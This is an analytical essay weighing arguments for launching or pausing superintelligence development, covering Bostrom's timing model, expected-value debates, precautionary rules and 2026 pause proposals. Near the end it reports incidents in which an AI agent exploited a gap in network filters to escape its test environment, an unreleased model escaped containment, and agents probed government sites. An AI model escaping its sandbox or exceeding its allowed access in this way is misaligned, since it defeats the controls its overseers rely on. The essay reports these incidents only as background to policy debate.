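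Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish what looks like an argument for rushing and then say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also doubts that the view matches what living people want. He suggests that an ordinary person wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

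In the forum discussion, Bostrom acknowledged that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study one part at a time when ethics is complicated. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A commenter who supported him cited survey research in which people didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

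His opponent answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. That seems right, and the 10% calculation shows why the difference matters. Studying one moral view at a time is sensible, but the conclusions then depend on that view, and the paper often omits this condition. For instance, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying that this depends on the moral view being studied.

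### Long life, and other ways to get it

Bostrom shows how the now-or-never limit changes if success brings only 60 years, but every model with a launch date uses 1,400 years. Putting 60 into his formula, with a 20% risk and 10% progress, raises the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years. An advocate of an early launch therefore has to argue for radical life extension as well as for successful alignment.

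Several commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to give people 1,400-year lives. If ordinary medicine has a 10% chance of doing so, never launching gives people an average of 176 years, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to 49%.

Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that lowers the death rate to its post-launch level as soon as the system is ready. At a 50% risk, this would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Confidence that the breakthrough was coming would be enough to justify a longer delay. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models safety progress in detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that people have shown little interest in cryonics, the freezing of bodies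 in the hope of later revival. He agreed that better treatments would be a good reason to wait longer. The objection still stands, because calculating a launch date without considering other treatments amounts to assuming they have no chance of succeeding.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. Another commenter pointed out that powerful people might align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude permanently. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the now-or-never limit would be just under 49%. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned system might not kill everybody, which would raise the chance of misalignment that people could tolerate.

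### Who sets the date

The models also have a single decision-maker who picks one launch date for everybody, but the best date varies from person to person. With 10% progress and a risk of 50%, someone with five years to live should want an immediate launch, because their threshold is about 65%. A child with 70 years ahead has a threshold of about 11% and should want to wait 14 years. Bostrom argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst-off should choose an earlier date, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He rejects the opposite view, that living far beyond 70 adds little to a life, because superintelligence could make those later years healthy.

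Häggström's most serious objection is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anybody takes such a risk, though he doesn't require everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison makes the omission worse, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission. When a similar complaint came up on the forum, Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but a model that adds up everyone's life-years can't show that it is acceptable for the old to impose a 50% risk on the young.

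Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, says that no one can simply set the date of superintelligence, and lists many ways in which attempts to pause could do harm. For these reasons, he writes, the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It does show that someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects success to bring very long lives, can rationally accept a risk that most people would find shocking. This conclusion holds for a range of probabilities, and the upper limit depends on how fast safety work goes and how much people care about anyone who isn't born yet.

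### Going ahead because nobody knows

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen made a different case for going ahead. He argued that AI will change the world so deeply that nobody can foresee the results, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He concluded that detailed predictions of doom deserve little trust and that people should go ahead. Unlike Bostrom's argument, Cowen's doesn't put a number on the risk or the benefits.

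The blogger Scott Alexander replied that not knowing how large a risk is doesn't make it small. Someone who can't predict anything about a technology has no more reason to expect safety than disaster. In the earlier example, complete ignorance of the risk likewise didn't settle whether to go now or pause.

Cowen's argument is stronger as a claim about history. Humanity has adopted many technologies without knowing where they would lead, and has survived all of them. But this record is evidence that the probability of catastrophe is low, so the argument no longer rests on ignorance. Critics can also question whether machines more capable than their makers belong in the same reference class as printing presses. And the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone.

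Nor can ignorance apply only to the dangers. If nobody can foresee what superintelligence will do, nobody can count on it to cure ageing.

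## The argument that a small chance of catastrophe is enough

Many people who want action on AI argue that a catastrophe would be so bad that even a small chance of it justifies doing something. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that even at a probability of 1%, people would accept measures that are "economically large and meaningful". The claim applies to probabilities of 1% and above. If it is sound, it should persuade nearly everyone quoted at the start, though not the superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38%.

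The argument needs four premises:

1. The chance of catastrophe is at least some stated figure, such as 1%.
2. The proposed action lowers that chance.
3. The action doesn't raise the chance of something comparably bad.
4. The action costs little compared with what it gains.

The argument that "even a 1% chance is enough" includes the probability of catastrophe but leaves out how much a proposed action would reduce it. If the risk is 1%, an action can lower it by at most one percentage point, and may not lower it at all. For example, a government ban on chatbots writing poetry would probably leave the risk at 1%.

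An action is worth taking on average if

(fall in this risk − rise in comparable risks) × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the action

The size of the original risk doesn't appear in this formula, except as a limit on how far it can fall.

Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, left mathematical research this year to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers reasons, for example, that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. This figure is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or at 50%, as long as the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the figure would be about 82,000 lives at a starting risk of 1% and 4.1 million at 50%.

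Gowers's sentence begins with "if", and we can't tell from the stakes whether the condition holds. The same mathematics might also help companies build more capable systems. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the work lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The work then saves about 1.6 million lives on average. If the chances are instead 45% and 55%, it loses about 800,000 lives on average. High stakes increase the harm from mistakes as much as the benefit from good safety work.

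### Chappell and Thorstad on small probabilities

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended the general idea in his essay *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He was partly answering David Thorstad, who had questioned the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time.

The hypothesis matters because it affects how much future there is to protect. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then survives four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, a gain of one century. Now suppose the risk is 20% this century and practically zero for a million years afterward. Removing this century's risk then gains 20% of 10,000 centuries, or 2,000 centuries on average.

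Thorstad wrote that the hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell replied that this isn't enough to show that the stakes are low, because a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes them high on average. In the example, someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk, should value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries, even though they are 99% sure the true figure is one century.

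In December 2025 Thorstad answered with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, which objects to defending an implausible claim by giving it a modest probability and pointing to the stakes, without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can do the same, he says, by naming a rival scenario. Pascal's wager recommends belief in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, but there might also be a god who punishes believers. Likewise, a dictator named Carol might torture every living being for a very long time. In the example, a 1% chance that survival leads to 10,000 centuries as bad as the hoped-for ones are good would cancel the gain. To decide between such scenarios, we have to compare how plausible they are.

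Chappell pointed out in the comments that his original argument made an exception for high stakes on the other side, and said he found such dystopias far less credible than the time of perils. That reply is easier to make about Carol than about a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power permanently, which some people who work on AI take as seriously as extinction.

Thorstad also argues that very low probabilities are common. Countless claims about the distant future contradict one another, so most of them must be very unlikely. The strongest version of the time of perils hypothesis requires the risk to be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination has a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. At one in 100,000, the hypothesis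 would add only a fiftieth of a century in the example. This is a serious objection to confident claims about the next million years, but a weaker one to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone this century, because that claim covers many possible futures and doesn't depend on what happens after the danger has passed.

Finally, repeating the move quickly shrinks the overall probability. Someone might give a 1% chance to a huge future population, 1% to the time of perils, and 1% to the moral view that we should care about tiny chances of vast rewards. If each figure is conditional on the earlier claims being true, the probability that all three are true is one in a million. The mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities that small. After eight such steps the probability is 10⁻¹⁶, below even the much lower cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ that the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed.

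Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him in the post. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and correcting the mistake of treating a claim as unimportant because it is probably false. He used 1% as an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable, and he wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thought the probability was negligible. A commenter suggested that the two really disagreed about the probability, and said he would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's figure was below one in 10,000.

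Chappell is right about the inference. But since he says he wasn't defending a number, his argument doesn't give someone who doubts the first premise a reason to accept it. The dispute also doesn't affect the second premise, because even certainty about the time of perils wouldn't show that a particular AI policy reduces the danger.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The case for acting on a small risk doesn't have to involve the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't rely on the argument from future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

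Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much spending the risk from AI would justify. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people at risk. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

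In his model, people choose what share of their income to spend on safety until the danger arrives. The spending leaves them less to consume, but makes them more likely to live out the rest of their lives. If they spend *g* years' worth of GDP in total,

remaining risk = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)ᵍ)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones picks a baseline for each uncertain quantity and a range to draw from:

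| Quantity | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (*δ*₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Removable share (*φ*) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Effect of one year's GDP (*ξ*) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model ten million times, drawing each input uniformly at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The average rose to 18.4% when he also counted the interests of one future generation the size of today's population, and to 20.7% when he instead let the risk range up to 10%.

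The model doesn't support spending at every probability. With the other quantities at their baselines, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%. It is also zero at a 1% risk if spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk.

The recommended amounts also look much too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If we count the cost of all ten years, the best amount at the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. A rough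 calculation with Jones's ranges suggests that some spending would then be justified in fewer than a fifth of the runs, instead of two thirds.

That doesn't mean governments should spend nothing. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about one in nine million, which saves American lives worth about $380 million, less than the spending itself. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, think $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. By the same method, that would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone. The first few billion dollars may well be far more effective than later ones, because researchers can start with the most promising work. But nobody has good evidence for either figure. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could therefore disagree about whether to spend anything, because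 one thinks safety research is ninety times as effective as the other does.

A similar assumption explains a result in Growiec and Prettner (2025). *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. The paper assumes that this payment would make a good outcome certain, so the 10% is the value of complete safety, which no existing programme can offer.

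### What Jones holds fixed

Jones assumes that more spending never raises the risk, so his model builds in the second and third premises. He also assumes that AI will be developed regardless, and that safety spending doesn't change how quickly it arrives or how much good it does. The model therefore leaves out, for example, the deaths that would result if a safety rule delayed a medicine. In a discussion of the paper, Danial Lashkari questions whether decisions about safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

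Jones draws the five quantities independently in his ten million runs, but the greatest risks may be the hardest to remove. If the highest risks always came with the smallest removable shares, the average removable risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.33%. The 65.1%, like the failure rate of the Inland Empire's water plan, isn't a probability that the policy is right.

Jones's model also has a single decision-maker, while the real risk crosses borders. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten every country at once. Chevalier estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark after adjusting for the years before the danger arrives. Governments have been far less willing to pay for protection against extinction than the usual value of a life implies, perhaps because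 people don't value humanity's survival as the sum of individual lives, or because they find small probabilities hard to judge.

Chevalier also warns that other countries may leave the spending to the United States. If the United States restricts its own AI development, some countries might take more risks to get ahead. Americans would then get a smaller reduction in risk than they were paying for, and the risk could even rise.

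### Planning for the worst case

Anyone who finds these effects too uncertain to estimate might prefer to rely on the precautionary principle, which is roughly that uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for ignoring it. Governments endorsed a version of it for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. But the Rio version covers only "cost-effective" measures, so a government still has to work out which measures reduce the danger and at what cost.

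A stronger version uses the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin. Because that rule can be extreme, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 using it only under conditions he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the conditions as follows:

1. Nobody knows the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
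2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example of precaution is buying insurance. Critics have challenged his claim to have found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture it, and points to the varied precautions navigators take.

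AI probably meets the first condition, because little evidence supports anyone's estimates. But someone who insists that the risk is at least 1% is claiming to know something about the likelihoods, and the more confident they are in that claim, the weaker the case for a rule that ignores likelihoods.

Whether AI policy meets the second condition depends on who is deciding. A healthy person who is happy with the world as it is may care little about what superintelligence could add, but someone dying of a disease it might cure cares a great deal. Bostrom's whole argument is about such gains above the minimum.

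The third condition implies that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, since otherwise maximin would only offer a choice between disasters. In the earlier example, a five-year pause guarantees a score of 60, while going now could score 0. Now suppose enforcing the pause might start a war that destroys civilisation, and this outcome scores 5. Maximin still favours the pause, by 5 to 0, but the pause's minimum is no longer acceptable, so Gardiner's conditions don't support using the rule. If someone scores the war at −5 because they think it would be worse than extinction, maximin favours going now. Neither result depends on the chance of war, which could be one in a million.

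A supporter of the pause might reply that such a war is unrealistic and fails the fourth condition. That condition is necessary, because people can imagine a disaster following from almost any choice. Jeroen Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, including one called the "anti-paranoia requirement". But ruling out unrealistic cases requires a judgement about plausibility. Once a case passes, its probability makes no further difference under maximin, so a small difference in plausibility near the cutoff can determine whether a disaster decides the whole question or is ignored. Someone who counts a 1% chance of extinction by AI as realistic can't then dismiss a 1% chance of disaster from the pause as unrealistic.

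Climate ethics faces the same difficulty, and two points made there also apply to AI. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue that a precautionary principle for catastrophes works when people can avoid the catastrophe at a relatively low cost, but stops giving useful guidance when the precautions may themselves be catastrophic, as they think some climate measures could be. They add that Rawls imagined one decision-maker choosing between two well-defined options, whereas climate policy involves many governments that don't know exactly what the ambitious option would look like.

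Two cautious rules can give different answers when the remedy does harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would certainly harm animals that drink from the lake. If losing the lake scores −12 and harming the animals −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so under maximin the lake should be left alone. Under the regret rule it should be treated, because treatment could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than treatment. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, but other writers prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

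### Caution that still counts the odds

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) offers a less extreme way to be cautious. A risk-avoiding person gives extra weight to bad outcomes but doesn't ignore good ones. For example, they might multiply a possible gain by the square of its probability instead of the probability itself, so a 90% chance of a gain gets a weight of 81%. Buchak argues that policymakers who don't know how other people feel about risk should be as cautious on their behalf as a reasonable person could be.

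In the earlier example, suppose the chance that alignment is hard is 10%. Going now has the higher ordinary expected value, at 90 against 87 for the pause. With Buchak's squared weights, going now scores 81 and the pause scores 84.3, which is its guaranteed 60 plus 81% of the extra 30 points it brings if alignment is easy. This more cautious rule favours the pause whenever the chance that alignment is hard exceeds about 7.4%, compared with 14.3% under ordinary expected value. At a 1% chance, going now is still better by almost nine points under the squared weights.

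This rule also accounts for the chance that the remedy backfires. Suppose the pause could itself end in a catastrophe that scores 0, and that this is equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard. If there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, the pause remains the better option only if its own chance of catastrophe is below about 2%.

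## The argument that a pause is the safer mistake

Some supporters of a pause compare two mistakes that governments could make. Stopping AI development that would have been safe delays its benefits, while allowing development that isn't safe may kill everyone. Stopping therefore looks like the safer mistake, and the comparison doesn't seem to require an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, made this argument in November 2026. She thinks people around her worry far too much about over-regulating AI, or about not finding exactly the right rules, when the stakes of under-regulating are so much higher. She thinks bad rules mostly slow development by accident, so she counts them among the less serious mistakes too. She also thinks that if AI development stopped, it would very probably start again. She compares worrying that it wouldn't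 to being on fire and refusing help in case you can never get warm again.

Over-regulation does little harm only if people can undo it. Later the same month wolajacy, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that they might not be able to. On this account, AI progress comes from cheaper chips and growing investment. Cheaper chips matter over the long run, but investment explains the recent burst of progress, and it depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding for the field.

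Grace and wolajacy could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about pausing, because they differ over whether a pause can be reversed. Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether a pause would hold and whether researchers would use the time well.

### Whether a stopped industry would restart

wolajacy's reasoning supports a long delay better than a permanent stop, because chips would go on getting cheaper. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of today's largest training run, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If spending stayed at today's level, developers could afford that run in about 17 years. If spending fell to a tenth of today's level, they would need about 25 years. Better algorithms would shorten both waits.

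A delay would still do serious harm. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about a billion people would die during a 17-year delay, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Their loss would be permanent, even though humanity could still build superintelligence later.

Investors have so far taken small delays calmly. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading after a six-week delay is very weak evidence of how investors would react if the whole industry stopped for five years.

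Grace argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters think. That's true, but people can remember a technology and still do without it. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987 and still has none working. Italy can buy electricity from neighbours that kept their nuclear stations, but in a worldwide AI halt nobody could buy the benefits from abroad. The pressure to restart would therefore be greater, but no country would be free to go first and show that restarting was safe.

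A small chance of a permanent stop matters more the worse a world without superintelligence would be. In the earlier example, going now scores 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard, while a five-year pause scores 90 and 60. Bostrom counts only the life-years of people now alive. By that standard, never building superintelligence would score about 3, because 40 years is about 3% of 1,400. Someone who also values later generations might score it at 40. The table gives the chance of hard alignment above which the pause is better.

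| Chance that the pause never ends | If "never" scores 3 | If "never" scores 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 26% | 21% |
| 20% | 36% | 26% |
| 50% | 63% | 41% |

If Grace is right that the chance of a permanent stop is around 1%, that risk barely matters, even to someone who scores the outcome at 3. If the chance is 50%, someone who thinks alignment is as likely to be hard as easy should pause if they give a permanent stop the higher score and go ahead if they give it the lower one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about restarting, and both sides rely mostly on intuition about it. Grace admits that she finds her opponents' view so odd that she may be missing something.

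### If the pause may not hold

The table covers the case where everyone obeys the pause. If a company or country drops out after a couple of years and others follow, people lose time without gaining any safety, and the quarrel over who cheated does some damage of its own.

| Outcome | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 0 |
| Pause that holds | 90 | 60 |
| Pause that fails | 80 | 0 |

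If there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, going now is worth 70 points on average. A pause that holds is worth 81, and one that fails is worth 56. If the pause holds with probability *h*, it is worth 81*h* + 56(1 − *h*), or 56 + 25*h*, so pausing is better than going now only if *h* is above 56%.

For any chance *p* that alignment is hard, the pause is better when

*h* > 20(1 − *p*) / (10 + 50*p*)

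| Chance that alignment is hard | Chance of holding that the pause needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | Not worthwhile even if certain to hold |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 8% |

A very worried person should therefore support a pause even if it will probably collapse. Someone moderately worried should support it only if it will probably hold, and may reasonably ask about inspections first. Most of the benefit comes from the case where alignment is hard, so the pause most needs to hold in that case. Danger might make governments more willing to comply or more tempted to cheat, as the discussion of correlations showed.

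These thresholds also assume that a failed pause wastes time but doesn't add to the danger. Suppose instead that the most careful companies stop, a careless one finishes first, and it sometimes causes a disaster that the others would have avoided. If that lowers the score of a failed pause from 80 to 50 when alignment is easy, then at a 30% chance of hard alignment, a pause is the better choice only if it has a more than 76% chance of holding.

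A pause that holds still doesn't help if researchers achieve nothing during it. The score of 60 assumed that five years of research would often solve a hard alignment problem. If the research were half as useful, the score would be 30. With a 30% chance of hard alignment, the pause would then need an 88% chance of holding to be better than going now. If the score fell below about 23, going now would be better even if the pause were certain to hold.

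In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 call for slower progress, Amodei wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". That is hard to guarantee. A company can move people and computers from building more capable models to safety research, but a government that bans large training runs can't make anyone use the time to do good research. Bostrom also expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. If so, five years of work before that point might achieve less than one year after it.

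### Fourteen ways to backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. He gives no probabilities for them. The list is most useful for checking what a supporter of the safer-mistake argument has assumed.

The argument assumes that a pause would stop dangerous work rather than just move it elsewhere. Bostrom warns that developers might go underground or the work might shift to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, the work might move from civilian companies to the military, where it would focus more on destructive uses and have less public oversight. Some countries might cheat on an international agreement, or countries might accuse each other of cheating and start a conflict. Even talking about a pause might convince governments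 that AI is a strategic prize and make them race harder.

The best answer to Grace's claim that bad rules mostly cause unintended slowing is that a rule could move AI research into secret military laboratories, which might slow it slightly and make it much more dangerous. Bostrom also describes rules that amount to "safety theater", where companies fill in forms and useful products come out later, but the real risks stay the same. This failure does fit Grace's description, since it mostly causes delay and expense.

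Supporters also assume that the danger won't be greater when the pause ends, but chips and algorithms could keep improving while nobody trains a frontier model. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year. After a five-year pause, the same budget would buy about 180 times as much effective computing power. Developers could then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in many steps, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers, which nobody could police. During the pause, people would also remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have helped with, including misuse of existing AI.

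The size of this problem depends on what a pause covers. The ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose would also cover computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms, which would otherwise build up during a pause. The problem also conflicts with wolajacy's objection. If a pause frightens investors away, they will pay for fewer new chips and less research, so the jump afterwards will be smaller. An opponent of a pause can think either outcome possible but shouldn't give both full weight.

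Timing matters because a pause can use up public goodwill. Bostrom suggests that if governments stop AI too early, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would really help. Something similar could happen if campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens, and no catastrophe follows. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks there is little time left in which a pause would be too early. Jurkovic suggests that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down, and that if the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would often require a pause or very aggressive pacing within six to twelve months.

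If Jurkovic's dates are right, waiting could mean missing the last good moment to pause. If they are wrong by ten years, a pause in 2027 may use up goodwill that governments need later. Jurkovic also wants outside groups to measure AI progress, how much of AI research is automated, and how companies divide their computing power. People who disagree about the dates could all support this, because the measurements would help them see who is right.

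A campaign could also do harm before any pause began. Bostrom worries that it might radicalise some people, push AI companies to play down the risks together, and leave safety researchers with less money and influence. Grace is much less worried about public involvement. She thinks some of her colleagues imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. Bostrom's narrower concern is that a halt is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

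A government strong enough to stop all secret AI work could also monitor many other activities, and Bostrom fears a shift towards totalitarian rule. He also fears that a short pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A recession caused by the pause might make that more likely, by leaving people pessimistic and quicker to fight over what they have.

Several of the fourteen entries exclude each other, so the list is less alarming than it looks. A pause can't both collapse after a year and last forever. Bostrom also notes some possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to a pause. One could write a similar list for going ahead. If a company released a system that killed a million people, frightened governments might impose the crude and lasting ban that opponents of a pause want to avoid.

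### One company, one country or the whole world

Many of these harms depend on who stops, for how long, and who makes them stop. Three cases from the 2026 debate show how much these details can vary.

| Proposal or event | Who stops | How long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt | OpenAI | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| Amodei's proposed law | AI companies, before using a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days | The US government |
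| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Everyone | No fixed end | Governments, by treaty |

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, reports that the pause was prompted by an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more safeguards, while ChatGPT and its service for outside developers kept running as usual.

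The September halt was OpenAI's second in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first came after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety then. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and would probably have to "hit pause" again.

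A company can enforce its own pause and end it at any time, so most of Bostrom's list doesn't apply. He considers this kind of pause relatively attractive, at least for a company that is ahead when superintelligence becomes possible, because it needs no new authorities and expires once a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that rivals keep working and reduce the company's lead.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that a company should be careful about when it uses up such a lead. He would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead until they are on the brink of superintelligence, and then use up their lead on safety research with very advanced systems. He calls the opposing view SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that such companies must stop now even if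 the race continues without them. He thinks this would give up the fallback plan while barely raising the chance of a global pause.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a sensible company would make any pause conditional. It would announce a halt, define it to suit its own teams, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed.

Suppose a company leads by six months, and a pause that its rivals joined would be worth eight months of lead. If the company stops for good and nobody joins, it loses all six months, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that rivals join is above 6/(6 + 8), or 43%. If it plans to resume after two months unless rivals join, it risks only those two months, and the chance only has to be above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. Alexander's objection is therefore strong against an unconditional pause but much weaker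 against a conditional one. However, the company would have to decide when its rivals had failed to respond, and Irving himself says that companies don't tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development, but not stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside companies. The law would also set a general pace for frontier AI and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

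Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has started with 14 days on its own. The six-week delay to its next model was a separate step, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A fixed wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, a 60-day wait covers a third of that time, and engineers can keep working with the previous model meanwhile. If AI could design its successor in a week, the wait would be the main thing slowing development. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year in which each model helps build the next, while Anthropic's 14 days would allow up to 26.

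The proposal avoids the problem of restarting, because development never stops. It is also far less ambitious, but a smaller delay isn't automatically easier to justify, because the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The short wait is easier to justify only if its days are unusually useful. They might be, because they come just after a new model is finished.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed the last of these. So his case against a pause depends on how likely safe development is, and he doesn't claim it holds whatever the probability of catastrophe.

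The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is the hardest to arrange. They are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty would limit training runs and track AI chips. Such a treaty would cover every country, so work could not move elsewhere as easily as under a national ban. Bostrom grants that with good inspections it could avoid some of the dangers of national bans that exempt the military. But he thinks a global halt is the most likely to become permanent, because there would be nowhere left for AI development to continue.

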